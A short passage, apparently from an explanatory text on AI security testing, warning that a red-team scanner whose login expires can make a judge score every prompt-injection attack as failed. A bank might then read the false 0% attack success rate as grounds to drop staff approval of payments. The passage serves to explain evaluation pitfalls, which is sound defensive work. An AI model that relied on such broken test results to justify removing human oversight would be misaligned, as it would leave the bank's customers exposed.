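A wrong scan result can be worse than no result. Without a scan, the bank would probably keep requiring a member of staff to approve each payment. If the scanner's login expired before the first prompt, the judge might mark every attack as a failure, and the bank could conclude from the resulting 0% attack success rate that it no longer needs those approvals.
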